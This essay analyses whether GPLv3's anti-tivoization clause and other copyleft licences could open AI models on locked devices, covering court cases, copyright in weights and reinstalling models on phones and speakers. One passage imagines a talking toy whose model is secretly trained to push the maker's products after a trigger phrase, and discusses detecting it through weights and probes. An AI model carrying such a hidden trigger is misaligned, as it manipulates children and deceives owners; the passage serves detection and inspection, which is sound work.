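German courts have dealt with similar questions about the FRITZ!Box, a home router made by AVM. In 2011 a Berlin court ruled on AVM's lawsuit against Cybits, whose parental-control software altered the router's firmware. The court held that AVM could not use copyright to stop Cybits from changing the parts under the GPL and installing the result. The ruling protected people who already had a way to modify the router, but it did not oblige AVM to provide one.

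Sebastian Steck, a software developer, bought a FRITZ!Box and found that the source code AVM gave him lacked the scripts he needed to compile and install modified versions of its LGPL libraries. He sued in Berlin in 2023, with funding from the Conservancy. AVM then supplied the missing material, and the court ordered it to pay his legal costs. The Conservancy announced the result in January 2025 as a victory for the right to reinstall software. But because AVM had supplied the material, the court never ruled on whether the LGPL entitled Steck to it, so another manufacturer could still contest the point.

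Developers have also sued over GPLv3 itself. In 2021, the team behind the chess program Stockfish sued the German company ChessBase for selling products based on Stockfish's code without meeting the licence's terms. They settled the following year. The anti-tivoization clause was not at issue because the products ran on ordinary computers, where customers could already install what they liked.

The record for the clause is much thinner. No court had tested companies' methods of compliance when Stevenson wrote in 2022, but a dispute over 3D printers may bring the clause closer to court. The Software Freedom Conservancy accuses Bambu Lab of violating the AGPLv3, a sister licence of GPLv3 for network software. The AGPLv3 contains the same installation clause, and a home printer is very likely a User Product. In *Become a Sustainer Now!*, the Conservancy asked in 2026 for $250,007 to fund work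 on Bambu Lab printers. It raised the money and is using part of it to hire a litigation lawyer.

### Protection or avoidance

Supporters of the clause can fairly say that it worked as a licence condition should. Programmers who chose GPLv3 did not want their work inside locked consumer devices, and many manufacturers respected that by leaving GPLv3 software out. Nobody had promised those manufacturers free use of Bash on any terms they liked. Most licence compliance happens without a lawsuit, so the shortage of court cases does not show that companies ignore the clause.

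But a household with a locked television gains nothing when the maker switches to another program, and may lose a little. If the maker goes back to an old GPLv2 version, the television is still locked and may have more security holes. If the maker writes a proprietary replacement, as Apple did for Samba, the customer no longer gets the source code for that part.

There is better evidence that companies avoided GPLv3 than that the clause protected users, at least on consumer devices. Yocto's setting and GENIVI's policy both show companies planning products to avoid GPLv3 software, whereas it is hard to name a popular device that its maker unlocked because of the clause. Some makers do let owners install their own software. For example, one of Corbet's readers describes Wi-Fi access points from the security company Sophos that allow this once a developer mode is on. But the reader does not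 attribute this to GPLv3, and such business equipment might not be a User Product.

Manufacturers could easily avoid the clause because the Linux kernel stayed on GPLv2, as did BusyBox, a compact set of basic tools used in many small devices. They could keep both and replace a handful of other programs. If Linux had moved to GPLv3, they would have had to open their devices, maintain an old kernel themselves or find another operating system. Corbet expects that many would have left Linux. Some might have stayed, since Linux is much harder to replace than Bash. The clause has never been tested on software that manufacturers could not easily do without.

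An AI developer who released an open-weight model with a similar condition would face the same problem. A speaker company that wanted to keep its devices locked could choose one of the many open-weight models without that condition. It would accept the condition only if the model were enough better than the alternatives to justify unlocking the speaker.

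## Can a copyright licence of this kind bind AI models?

An AI developer who put an anti-tivoization condition on an open-weight model would rely on copyright to enforce it, as the GPL does. A manufacturer that copies a GPLv3 program into thousands of televisions has to accept the licence, because otherwise it infringes copyright, but a person who only receives and runs the program does not. In Jacobsen v. Katzer (2008), a US appeals court confirmed that programmers can enforce the conditions of an open-source licence through copyright, even if they charge nothing for the software.

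The condition therefore binds a company only if the company uses a work whose copyright someone else holds, and does so in a way that needs permission. For AI models, it is doubtful whether either requirement is met.

### When a developer needs permission

A phone maker that uses only its own software and recordings needs no licence from anyone. Most developers do use other people's material, but they can usually find some that isn't copyleft. Many train their models with PyTorch, which has a permissive licence that lets companies put the code into closed products. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that 61.4% of the 500 most-downloaded models on the sharing site Hugging Face also had permissive licences.

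A developer might still ship copyleft software that runs a model, fine-tune a copyleft model, or train a model with copyleft software or on copyleft code. In the simplest case, a speaker contains a GPLv3 program that loads and runs a model. The maker must provide Installation Information for that program. But the weights are usually in a separate file, and the maker could argue that they are a separate work with their own licence. In the other cases, the developer's duties depend on how copyright law treats weights.

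### Copyright in weights

American copyright protects only works with a human author. A federal appeals court confirmed this in Thaler v. Perlmutter (2025), where the plaintiff had named his AI system as the sole author of a picture. An algorithm sets a model's weights during training, and nobody chooses the individual numbers. Courts have not settled whether copyright protects weights, but Chae and colleagues think it is less likely to protect weights than source code.

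Model weights differ from object code, which American courts have protected since the 1980s even though compilers produce it automatically. A compiler translates a text that a person wrote, so the object code still contains the programmer's work. Developers write the training program and choose the data, but the weights are not a translation of either.

A better argument is that developers make creative choices about what goes into a model. They select the training examples, write some of them, and decide which behaviour to reward. The US Copyright Office judges AI-assisted works case by case. *AI, Copyright, and the Commons* (Hollich, 2026) gives the example of Kent Keirsey's *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, an image that the Office registered because Keirsey had selected and arranged its AI-generated parts. But Keirsey could see the parts he was arranging, whereas a developer who adds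 a thousand sample conversations to the training data has little idea which weights will change. The conversations may be protected as text without giving the developer any copyright in the weights.

If a court accepted this argument, the protection would probably cover only close copies. That might be enough for an anti-tivoization condition, since a speaker company would normally copy the whole weights file.

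The question is also open in the European Union. EU copyright law protects a work if it is the author's own intellectual creation, and the EU's Court of Justice held in Football Dataco v. Yahoo (2012) that labour and skill alone do not meet this standard. A separate EU right protects databases that took substantial investment, but the court has held that this means investment in collecting existing data, not in creating new data, so the millions a developer spends on training may not count. The right also applies only to collections of independent items, and a single weight means nothing without the others.

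If copyright does not protect weights, a developer could try to enforce the condition as a contract, but that would bind only people who agreed to it. Chae and colleagues note that American courts have been sceptical of terms that a website merely links to. A site could require everyone to click "I agree" before downloading a model, but a speaker company that got the file from someone else would not have agreed to the terms.

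The Software Freedom Conservancy's case against Vizio would not solve this problem, even if the court accepts that the GPL is a contract. A television maker has a reason to accept the GPL's terms because it needs permission to copy Linux, but it would not need permission to copy model weights that nobody holds copyright in.

### Putting the GPL on a model

Even if copyright protects weights, the GPL's terms are hard to apply to them. Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *They've Stolen My GPL-Licensed Model!*, turned the terms of common licences into logical rules and wrote a program to apply them to the steps in building a model. They had to interpret the GPL broadly for it to cover models at all, for instance by extending its rules for source code to weights. They rated GPLv3's clarity as a model licence at 2.5 out of 4.

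The paper tests the program on two language models, one under the AGPLv3 and the other under GPLv3. The program warned that selling access to a combination of the two models as an online service required disclosing the source code. It gave no such warning for selling only text that the combined model had generated. It also gave no warning for offering the AGPLv3 model alone, unmodified, as a service, because the AGPL's network clause applies only to modified versions. GPLv3 has no network clause, so a company can fine-tune a GPLv3 model, keep the new weights secret and sell access. The paper warns that a licensee can close off a GPL-licensed model in this way "without violating any terms".

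These results rest on the authors' reading of the licences, and they propose new model licences as the remedy. Their warning about services is correct, but a company that sells a speaker with the weights inside does pass on a copy, so it can't avoid GPLv3's terms in the same way.

Distillation, which means training a new model to imitate the outputs of an existing one, could let the speaker company avoid the GPLv3's terms. In Duan and colleagues' scheme, the new model performs similarly but contains no part of the original. If courts agree, the company could distil a GPLv3 speech model and lock the result into its speakers under its own terms. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that this is uncertain, giving the example of SmolLM-360M-Instruct, a small model whose developers fine-tuned it on text generated by Meta's Llama 3.1. One could call it a derivative of Llama, or argue that Llama's licence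 does not apply because the developers never used Llama's weights in training.

Treating weights as source code could also give companies a way around the anti-tivoization clause. GPLv3 requires Installation Information only from companies that convey object code. If weights are source code, a speaker company could argue that it has already given its customers the source and owes them no keys. A court might well reject this argument as contrary to the clause's purpose. Still, a developer who wanted the clause to cover a model would be wise to name the weights expressly.

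### Models trained on GPL code

GPLv3 covers works "based on" the original program, which it defines as works that copy or adapt the program in a way that requires copyright permission. So the licence covers a model trained on GPLv3 code only if copyright law treats the model as a copy or adaptation of that code. By December 2025, no court had squarely held that a model is either, according to Terms.Law's *Training on open source code* (2025).

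Courts have begun to decide whether AI models contain copies of the works they were trained on, though in cases about works other than software. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled for GEMA, a German music rights society, against OpenAI. It found that ChatGPT's model contained copies of song lyrics, which the chatbot had reproduced in its answers. The same month, England's High Court reached the opposite result in the photo agency Getty Images' case against Stability AI. It held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty's pictures, because the model does not store them.

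American courts have not yet ruled on whether a model can contain a copy of a work (Lemley and Cooper, 2026, *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*). They have generally rejected the broader claim that a model is a derivative work simply because its developer trained it on copyrighted material. Lemley and Cooper think courts applying current law will most likely ask whether it is straightforward to extract the work from the model, though they consider that approach unsatisfying as policy.

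Under that test, a coding model that recites a GPL-licensed function when someone asks an ordinary question probably contains a copy of it. But most of the GPL code in the training data could not be recovered from the model, so its authors would have no claim on the model. Even the programmer who wrote the recited function might not be able to force the model's release. Courts usually award money or order the infringer to stop, and they would be unlikely to make a company release an entire model under the GPL because of one function.

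Training itself gives GPL programmers even weaker grounds for a claim. GPLv3's main duties begin only when someone conveys a copy, so a company probably doesn't breach the licence by downloading GPLv3 code and training a model on it.

### The Contextual Copyleft AI licence

A new licence could set conditions on training itself. *The case for contextual copyleft* (Shanklin, Hine and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Contextual Copyleft AI (CCAI) licence. Programmers would apply it to their code, and anyone who trained a generative model on that code would have to make the model's architecture and training data freely available. DigiconAsia reported in June 2026 that the licence had no final text yet (*Digital ethics researchers propose copyleft licensing for AI models*).

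The authors ask whether the idea is feasible under current copyright law, whether the policy reasons for copyleft in ordinary software also hold for AI, and what benefits and risks it would have in both settings. They expect it to give programmers more control, encourage open-source AI and reduce "open-washing", where a company advertises a model as open while withholding important parts.

The DropTimes' *Open Source AI Debate Moves Toward Provenance and Reproducibility* reports that the authors consider the licence permissible only if training is not fair use, the American exception that allows some copying without permission. If training is fair use, a developer can ignore the licence. In June 2025, two California judges found that Anthropic and Meta had made fair use of books for training, though the judge in Meta's case stressed that the writers suing Meta had offered too little evidence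 of harm to their market. Earlier that year, a Delaware court had rejected Ross Intelligence's fair use defence for a legal research tool trained on a competitor's material. The Third Circuit, an appeals court, also ruled against Ross in September 2026 but distinguished its tool from generative AI. For now, the American decisions on generative models mostly favour developers.

EU law has an exception for text and data mining, the analysis of works by computer. Stober and Dornis (2025), in *Generative AI Training and Copyright Law*, accept that most lawyers think the exception covers the training of generative models, but argue that such training is fundamentally different from data mining. Open Future's *Copyright challenges in open source AI development in the European Union* (2026) recommends that legislators settle the matter by stating that the exception covers training.

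A Hungarian publisher is suing Google in the first generative AI case before the EU's Court of Justice. Advocate General Szpunar advised the court on the case on 3 November 2026 (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026). According to the court's press release, he wants it to rule the questions about training inadmissible, partly because nothing shows that Google trained its models on the publisher's articles (*Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026). Hollich lists the case among recent decisions and reports the result as being that the exception allows training. But an Advocate General only advises, and the court may disagree or say nothing about training.

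Copyright holders can opt out of the general EU exception by expressly reserving their rights. A European programmer who adopted the CCAI licence would probably want to include such a reservation so that commercial developers would again need permission.

Shanklin and colleagues think the licence is viable only alongside strong regulation of how people use AI, because open generative models carry a higher risk of misuse than ordinary open-source software. The licence could not easily regulate use itself, because, as Chae and colleagues explain, the accepted definition of open source rules out restrictions on particular fields of use, and the GPL forbids adding further restrictions.

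The CCAI licence also shares the GPL's practical weakness. A developer who dislikes the terms can leave the code out of the training data, and few individual programs matter much to a model trained on millions. The licence would have to cover a large share of all useful code before excluding that code put a developer at a disadvantage. The licence also governs disclosure, so it would not unlock a device such as a speaker.

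### A locked camera with a YOLO model

The existing clause may already apply to some AI products. Suppose a company sells a home camera that accepts only software signed by the company and tells people from pets using YOLO, a family of models for detecting objects in images. Ultralytics releases its versions of YOLO under the AGPLv3, which has the same installation clause as GPLv3, and a home camera is a User Product. If the camera contains a compiled Ultralytics program under that licence, the camera's maker must give its customers Installation Information for the program. An owner who wanted fewer alerts about cats could then change how the program handles them and install her own version.

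Ultralytics claims much more than this. Its *License YOLO* page states that the AGPLv3 covers the company's training code and "the models produced by that training code", even if a customer trains a model from scratch. By the company's account, the customer must either publicly release the source code of the whole project, including the larger application and, where applicable, the weights, or buy an Enterprise License. The page lists cameras among the products that need one. In a forum reply, *YOLOv11 AGPL License for On-Premises Use*, the company adds that giving the source privately to a single customer is not enough.

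Parts of this are hard to find in the AGPLv3. The licence covers a program's output only if the content of that output is itself a covered work. A camera maker could argue that weights it trained on its own pictures contain none of Ultralytics' code, just as a novel contains none of the word processor's. The licence requires the maker to offer source code to the people who receive the program, rather than to the public. It extends to works based on the program, but not to separate programs that are merely on the same device.

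Ultralytics sells an alternative licence to the AGPLv3, so it has a commercial interest in reading the AGPLv3 broadly. Its reading may still be right, but no reported court decision has confirmed it.

The weights matter most when a maker converts a YOLO model to run on the camera's accelerator with the chip company's software, because the camera may then contain none of Ultralytics' programs.

| What the maker ships in the camera | Does the maker owe Installation Information? |
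|---|---|
| A compiled Ultralytics program under the AGPLv3 | Yes, for the program |
| Only weights that Ultralytics trained | Only if copyright protects the weights and they count as object code |
| Only weights that the maker trained from scratch with Ultralytics' code | Probably not, though Ultralytics claims that the AGPLv3 covers them |
| Any of these under an Enterprise License | No |

Ultralytics can offer the Enterprise License because a copyright holder can license the same code to different people on different terms. A camera maker can therefore buy an exemption from the anti-tivoization clause and keep the camera locked. The camera's owner has no say in this, because the clause is a condition of the copyright holder's permission, which the copyright holder can waive. Ultralytics also lets paying customers keep ownership of the models they train.

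### Stockfish and Fat Fritz 2

The dispute over the chess program Fat Fritz 2 came close to testing how GPLv3 applies to neural networks, which modern chess programs use to judge positions. The Stockfish developers sued ChessBase over Fat Fritz 2 and another program, Houdini 6.

Stockfish's developers complained that ChessBase's customers had received neither the text of the GPL nor the source code. They terminated ChessBase's licence and sued in Munich. Before the July 2022 hearing, Stockfish's *public court hearing soon* said the developers had asked the court to stop ChessBase from distributing Stockfish in any form.

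FSFE (2022) reports that ChessBase and the Stockfish developers settled on 7 November 2022. ChessBase agreed to stop selling products with Stockfish code for a year, after which the developers would restore its licence. It also agreed to appoint a compliance officer. The developers did not ask for damages.

The settlement term that Chessengeria quotes requires any neural network ChessBase offers for use with Stockfish to be under GPLv3 or a compatible licence. This applies both to networks compiled into the program and to those the program loads when it runs, so ChessBase cannot avoid the requirement by putting the weights in a separate file.

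Ultralytics would like that result for YOLO, but ChessBase accepted it in a private settlement that binds nobody else. The court did not decide whether GPLv3 would have required it. Parties can agree to more than a licence requires, and ChessBase had good reason to, because it needed the developers' permission to sell products based on Stockfish again. A speaker company that had trained its own model and used no copyleft software would have had no reason to agree to such a term.

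## What would a user need to receive in order to inspect or modify a model?

If ChessBase releases a neural network under GPLv3 to comply with its settlement, its customers are entitled to the source code, which GPLv3 defines as the preferred form for making modifications. But GPLv3 does not mention neural networks. A customer who wanted to change the network might want only the weights file, or also the chess positions that ChessBase trained it on.

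### The preferred form depends on the change

The starting point for modifying a model depends on what the user wants to change. With an ordinary program, the user starts from the source code whether they are fixing a spelling mistake or rewriting half the features.

Someone who wants to adapt a dictation model to her voice needs the weights, the architecture and the details of how the model represents sound and text. She supplies the recordings herself and can use ordinary fine-tuning software. The developer's training data would still help a little, because fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples can make a model worse at everything else, and mixing in some of the original examples is a common remedy.

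Suppose a library finds that its model was trained on a batch of fake medical leaflets. Fine-tuning may stop the model from repeating them without removing everything it learned from them. The dependable method is to delete the leaflets from the training data and retrain the model. In a 2024 exchange on LWN, a news site for Linux developers, one reader said he could not make a model "unlearn" something without the original data. Another replied that he could always start from random numbers and train on his own data, which is true, but doing so would replace the model instead of modifying it.

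| Change | What the person needs from the developer | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Teach a dictation model one person's voice | Weights, architecture, input format | Small |
| Improve a model's Welsh | The same, and perhaps some original data | Small to moderate |
| Remove the influence of certain documents | Training data, code and settings | Full retraining |
| Redesign the architecture | Training data and code | Full retraining |

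Device makers often round a model's weights to save memory before installing it. Developers usually fine-tune the more precise version and round it afterwards, so an owner who copies the weights off her phone may have a worse starting point for changing the model than the maker has.

### What retraining costs

The gap between the top and bottom of that table is enormous. As an illustration, take a model with 3 billion weights, small enough for a good phone, and 10 trillion tokens of training text. (A token is a word or part of a word.) Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weights:

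6 × (3 × 10⁹) × 10¹³ = 1.8 × 10²³ operations

An accelerator that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would need about 125,000 hours. At $2 an hour, that would cost $250,000. A thousand accelerators could finish in a little over five days.

Fine-tuning the same model on 10 million tokens takes a millionth of the computation. The same accelerator would finish in seven and a half minutes, for about 25 cents. A home graphics card a tenth as fast would need 75 minutes, if it had enough memory. Fine-tuning with an adapter reduces the memory required. These figures exclude failed attempts and data preparation, which can easily cost more than the computation.

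So a household could realistically use the weights, while a right to the training data and code would mostly benefit universities, charities and rival companies. The household could still benefit from that second right if someone else retrained the model and shared the result. Few television owners compile Linux themselves, and those who install a modified version usually get it from someone who does. But a volunteer can compile Linux on an ordinary computer, whereas retraining this model would cost $250,000.

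### Weights, training data or a description of the data

*Free/Open Source Software in the Era of AI Hype* (Zacchiroli, 2025) lists training data, a training pipeline and weights among the components of an AI system. Free software organisations disagree about which of these a developer must release, and they disagree mostly about the data.

The most permissive view is that weights are enough, because people modify models by fine-tuning them. One of the drafts discussed in 2025 by members of Debian, the volunteer project behind a widely used version of Linux, came close to this view. Zacchiroli wrote on the project's mailing list that the draft focused on whether people could modify a model in practice. A rival draft, titled "Training data is not source code", still called for information about the data.

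The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which approves open-source licences, also settled on information about the training data rather than the data itself. Its Open Source AI Definition, version 1.0 of October 2024, requires the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and "data information" detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system from the same or similar data. The OSI justifies this compromise by citing copyright exceptions in the EU, Japan and Singapore, which let developers train on works that they have no right to pass on. A rule requiring the data itself would exclude those developers, however willing they were to be open. The definition may change, as the OSI has begun a series of meetings about the definition's future, according to its *Open Source AI Salons* (2026).

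In a passage quoted by FOSS Force, the Free Software Foundation (FSF) holds that a machine learning application is not free unless all its training data and the related scripts are. It allows that using a nonfree application may be ethically excusable if it helps with a specialised job that is vital to society, such as diagnosing disease or injury. Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses* includes the FSF's 2026 list of what users need to control their computing: complete training inputs, training settings, the trained model and the source code. Boing Boing's *Free Software Foundation demands freedom from Anthropic, not money* reports that the FSF wants Anthropic to share the same four things with every user. However, the FSF has not finished its formal criteria, and the Free Software Directory's *Machine Learning Team* page says that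 the FSF's catalogue rates only the software part of machine learning applications.

The Software Freedom Conservancy also rejects the OSI's compromise. In *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of “Open Source”*, Kuhn (2024) wrote that the definition now differs significantly from what most software freedom advocates believe. The Conservancy added that the OSI had decided too early, based on a tiny number of systems, and had therefore endorsed bad ones. The Conservancy's ideal is "FOSS in, FOSS out, FOSS throughout", meaning free and open-source software at every stage. Its latest guidance, *LLM Backed Generative AI Recommendations* (2026), offers best practices, "not definitions or requirements", for programmers who use AI to write code.

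Debian has considered a rule as strict as the FSF's. The proposal in Debian's *General Resolution* (2025) would have kept a model out of the main part of the system if its developer withheld the original training data or program, even if the weights had a free licence. According to its appendix, such a model might still satisfy the OSI. One supporter of the proposal named the cost and difficulty of hosting the raw data as a main argument against it. The proposer withdrew it before a vote. Thorsten Glaser resubmitted his counter-proposal in February 2026. That August, Debian voted in *General Resolution* (2026) on contributions written with AI, so the vote did not settle what a free model must include.

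The best argument for requiring the data comes from what developers do. In *What does "preferred form" really mean in Open Source?*, a thread on the OSI's forum, one participant reasoned that AI builders keep changing their data, so no definition of the preferred form can leave the data out. Another compared fine-tuning to editing a compiled program byte by byte. (A poll in the thread favoured data over weights by 87% to 13%, but only fifteen people voted.)

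Weights are as unreadable as object code, but developers routinely fine-tune their own models with good results, whereas programmers avoid patching object code if they have any alternative. If the preferred form for modification is whatever the developer works from, it includes the weights for some changes and the training data for others. A rule that covered only one would leave some owners without what they need.

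A description of the training data is a weaker substitute for the data than the OSI has suggested. The OSI says in *A Journey toward defining Open Source AI* that its requirements let others build on a system "using the same information as the original developers". A critic replied that the original developers had the data. Similar data may produce a similarly capable model, which is enough for someone who wants a replacement, but the library can't use it to find out whether the fake leaflets were in the original data.

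The usefulness of a description also depends on how detailed it is. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market must publish a summary of its training content, even if the model is open source. In its summary for Apertus 1.5, the Swiss National AI Institute (2026) gives the amount of text by ticking a box for more than 10 trillion tokens. The next category down covers 1 billion to 10 trillion. A developer can publish much more elsewhere, but nobody could rebuild a dataset from such broad categories alone.

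*AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong et al., 2026) treats openness as a matter of degree and recommends the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework as the standard for measuring it. The framework's highest tier requires the raw training data, intermediate versions of the model and the logs. Tiers suit a regulator better than a yes-or-no definition because the regulator could ask for more openness from some products than from others.

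### The AI Model Component Note

The most detailed attempt to fit these materials into existing copyleft licences is inno3's AI Model Component Note, in version 1.1-draft since June 2026. It applies where a model is part of a copyleft program. Alongside GPLv3's Corresponding Source it puts "Model Corresponding Information", which has six items:

- (a) a specification of the architecture in a documented, machine-readable format;
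- (b) the weights in a standard or well-documented format;
- (c) the complete source code for training, fine-tuning and evaluation, including the preparation of the data;
- (d) the training settings, with the random seeds where exact repetition is feasible;
- (e) a description of the training data good enough to assemble an equivalent dataset, the data itself where the law allows, or a list of where to get it, possibly for a fee;
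- (f) instructions for retraining, fine-tuning or replacing the model and putting it back into the program.

The Note requires the distributor to provide all this in the forms it uses or holds to modify the model, "without degradation". A speaker company that fine-tunes precise weights but ships rounded ones would therefore have to provide the precise ones too.

The Note makes broad exceptions. It does not cover a model that only shares a disk with the program, or one that the program calls through a public API. If the law prevents a company from passing on some data, the company must supply the rest and document what is missing and why. A company that builds on someone else's pre-trained model must identify that model precisely and document its own steps, but it does not have to obtain materials it never had.

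This last carve-out is reasonable, since a small company can't hand over data that another developer kept secret, but it could cover most products. For example, a speaker company that downloads an open-weight model and fine-tunes it on a few thousand commands would have to give its customers material about those commands, but not about the trillions of tokens used to train the original model.

Item (f) resembles Installation Information, but it covers putting a changed model back into the program and does not mention a device that rejects the result. Where the program is under GPLv3, the anti-tivoization clause can cover that case. The clause applies only to object code, so it helps the owner that inno3 also regards weights as functionally equivalent to object code.

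The Note's legal force is doubtful. It only interprets a licence, so the licence prevails wherever the two conflict. inno3 admits that a judge could disagree with the interpretation, but expects it to deter companies from relying on the licence's silence. inno3 cites the note that Linus Torvalds attached to Linux, which says that ordinary programs running on the kernel are not derivative works.

That precedent gives inno3 less support than it needs. Torvalds's note gives people permission to do something, and a copyright holder who later sued them for it would look unreasonable. Under the AI note, people have more obligations than they may have thought. A court has much less reason to hold a company to one side's demanding interpretation, particularly if other contributors to the program never endorsed it. No one has tried the AI note on a working product either, and the first candidate,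 a licence-compliance tool called Hermine that inno3 helps to maintain, does not yet contain a model.

### Copyleft and reproducibility

Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, thinks there is a more basic difficulty than the choice of materials. Copyleft gives people the source code, but they run the object code. The source is useful to them only because a disclosed process turns it into the object code, which lets them learn about the program by studying the source and change the program by editing the source. Hatta considers this link, more than the duty to share alike, the core of copyleft.

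He argues that models lack such a link. The weights depend on the training code, data and settings, but also on the random numbers drawn during training, the software versions and the chip design. An outsider who gets only some of these cannot rebuild the model, or even check that the published weights came from the published process. Even if a developer released all 17 components in the Model Openness Framework, someone who trained the model again might still get different weights.

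Hatta's remedy is to extend reproducible builds to AI. A build is reproducible if anyone who starts from the same declared inputs gets a bit-for-bit identical result. For a model, the inputs would include the exact training data, so the OSI's "data information" would not suffice. He concedes that this is unrealistic for a model with a trillion weights at 2026 prices, and would start with small, specialised models. Few users could rebuild a model themselves, so independent bodies would do it and publish the results.

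Hatta is right that models lack reproducible builds, but copyleft depended on them less than he says. The GPL dates from 1989 and has never required identical rebuilds, while programmers, by Hatta's account, have worked on reproducible builds for only a little over a decade. An owner who compiles her television's software with a newer compiler gets a slightly different file, but the television still works. Similarly, someone who retrains a speech model without the fake leaflets doesn't need the new weights to match the old ones, because she wants them to be different.

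Reproducibility matters much more for inspection than for modification. If an independent group retrains our 3-billion-weight model and gets identical weights, everyone knows that the weights came from the declared data, with nothing secretly added. The check costs another $250,000, but only one trusted group has to pay for it. It would not show how the model will respond to questions nobody has asked it.

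### What weights reveal

A person with the weights can run the model on her own computer, as often as she likes, without the maker's permission or knowledge. She can compare the file's fingerprint with that of the file on the device to make sure she is testing the right model. She can also repeat a test exactly, though this is difficult. Even with every deliberate source of randomness switched off, the same question can produce different answers, depending on how many other requests the system processes at once. In September 2025 the AI company Thinking Machines Lab removed this effect and got identical outputs from 1,000 runs of Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model. Hatta reports that the first version of the fix reduced the system's output per second by about 61.5%, which is acceptable for an investigator.

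But the investigator still has to think of the right test. Suppose a talking toy recommends the maker's products only after a child says a certain five-word phrase. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words there are 10²⁰ possible phrases, and at 10,000 tests a second it would take more than 300 million years to try them all. She could start with likely phrases, such as those about birthdays and Christmas, and might well find the right one. If she didn't, she couldn't be sure that the toy had no such trigger.

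With the weights, she can also examine the model's internal workings as it runs. Interpretability researchers record the numbers that pass between a model's layers and search them for patterns. They might train a simple detector, called a probe, to recognise when the toy's model is processing something about shopping, then suppress that pattern and see whether the recommendations stop. Someone who can only ask the toy questions can do none of this. The weights also let her calculate which changes to a phrase make a recommendation more likely, so she can search for phrases that trigger one far faster than by trying them at random.

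These methods work best for someone who already has a suspicion to test. A probe can find information that the model contains but does not use, so the suppression test is needed to check whether the information affects the output. Even a successful test explains only one behaviour under the conditions tested. Nobody can yet read through a large model's weights and list everything it will do, as a programmer might with the source code of a small program. A commenter in LWN's *Comments on “Debian debates AI models and the DFSG”* (2025) concluded that free software concepts are hard to apply to models, because even experts struggle to explain a particular answer or correct a particular fault. That is a fair objection to promising people that having the weights would let them inspect a model, but it goes too far as an objection to a right to modify, since the owner of the dictation model can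 tell whether it now transcribes her speech correctly without knowing which weights changed.

Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make a similar complaint about open-weight models in general. They call the weights a "finished artifact" and argue that without the training data and the details of later training, outside researchers cannot verify safety claims or fully understand why a model behaves as it does. Their claim that researchers can only observe outputs overlooks probes and similar methods, but they are right that some questions are about the training. The most direct evidence of whether the toy's maker deliberately taught it to advertise would be the conversations it was fine-tuned on. The parent's researcher could search those in an afternoon for the names of the maker's products.

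## What would let an owner install a different model on a locked device?

An owner can replace a model without the old one's weights or training data. She can download an open-weight model and, if she likes, fine-tune it at home. But the device has to accept the new model, run it fast enough and use it for the jobs the old one did.

### Built-in models on phones

Phone owners can already run other models. In June 2026 Apple announced two new models that run on its devices, one with 3 billion weights and one with 20 billion that works only on the most capable devices. Apps don't have to use either. App developers can now use Core AI, the software that runs Apple's own models on the device, and through it the Neural Engine, Apple's accelerator. Apple's *Integrate on-device AI models into your app using Core AI* (2026) offers them open-weight models adapted to Apple's chips, including Qwen and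 Mistral.

An iPhone owner can therefore install an app that uses a different model, but this doesn't change the model the phone uses for dictation. She also depends on the app developer's choice of model. Apple's *What's new in AI & machine learning* explains that an app can now use the same programming interface for Apple's model and other companies' models, such as Claude. In Anthropic's instructions for developers, the app determines which model handles each session.

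On Android phones, Google's small model, Gemini Nano, runs inside a system service called AICore. According to Google's *Gemini Nano* page, AICore also updates the model and applies safety filters. Google's *Overview of the ML Kit GenAI APIs* says all apps using Gemini Nano share one copy. In a 2026 talk, Muntenescu and Gaymond contrasted AICore with LiteRT, a separate Google product that developers can use to run their own models. The *Gemini Nano* page describes no way for the phone's owner to put a different model into AICore.

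For a while, Apple went further and let outsiders modify its built-in model. Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training* describes a toolkit, for version 26 of its operating systems, that let registered developers train adapters on their own examples. Apple suggested 100 to 1,000 examples for a basic skill. Developers could test an adapter freely but needed Apple's permission to ship it in an app. They also had to train a new adapter for each version of the model, because an adapter works only with the version it was trained for.

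In June 2026 a developer asked on Apple's forum, in the thread *Adapter Training Toolkit*, for a version of the toolkit that would work with OS 27. The reply was "we're no longer supporting adapters as of OS 27", with no reason given. In May 2024 Google told developers that they could supply an adapter for Gemini Nano. A developer with a Pixel 9 could not find the interface for doing so and asked about it in the thread *LoRA in AI Core*. Google's current page no longer makes the offer.

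Apple's adapters worked only inside the app that supplied them, so they would not have helped the person who wants dictation tuned to her voice. She needs access to the system to change what the phone itself does.

### From the startup check to the accelerator

A smart speaker is a harder case than a phone because it may not run outside apps. Suppose its owner wants an assistant that understands Welsh. If the speaker runs only a signed operating system, she needs either a signing key that it accepts or the maker's procedure for turning off the signature check. Alternatively, the maker could leave the check on and have its approved system load a model from a folder that the owner controls. This would suit many owners better, since few people want to maintain an operating system to change one file.

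The system may also accept only model files signed by the maker, in which case the owner needs it to accept files she has signed too. If the maker has encrypted the old model, she needs the decryption key to read or fine-tune it, but not to replace it. She also needs a description of the input the speaker's other software sends to the model and the output it requires. For example, a model that can interpret a request for music in Welsh still can't play any unless it produces the command the music player requires.

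The system also has to let her program use the accelerator for as long as it needs to. Google limits how much each app may use Gemini Nano and allows it only while the app is in the foreground. Google's *Get started with Prompt API* also says each request must be under 4,000 tokens. These limits are reasonable on a phone with a small battery and many apps, but a speaker's assistant has to work when no one is looking at it. Android Authority complains that Google's tools for Gemini Nano give developers far less than direct access to the hardware and that Samsung has withdrawn its own developer tools, though it welcomes LiteRT as a replacement.

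Even with permission, the owner needs a compiler that converts her model into instructions for that particular accelerator. Google's *LiteRT* announcement of May 2025 explains that each chip vendor typically supplies its own compiler and related software, which must match the exact version of the chip. LiteRT hides some of these differences. It can convert a model in advance or on the phone, and according to Google's second *LiteRT* announcement, it falls back on the graphics chip or main processor if the accelerator can't do the work. This fallback can be slow, since in Google's own tests accelerators were up to 25 times faster than the main processor and up to five times more energy-efficient.

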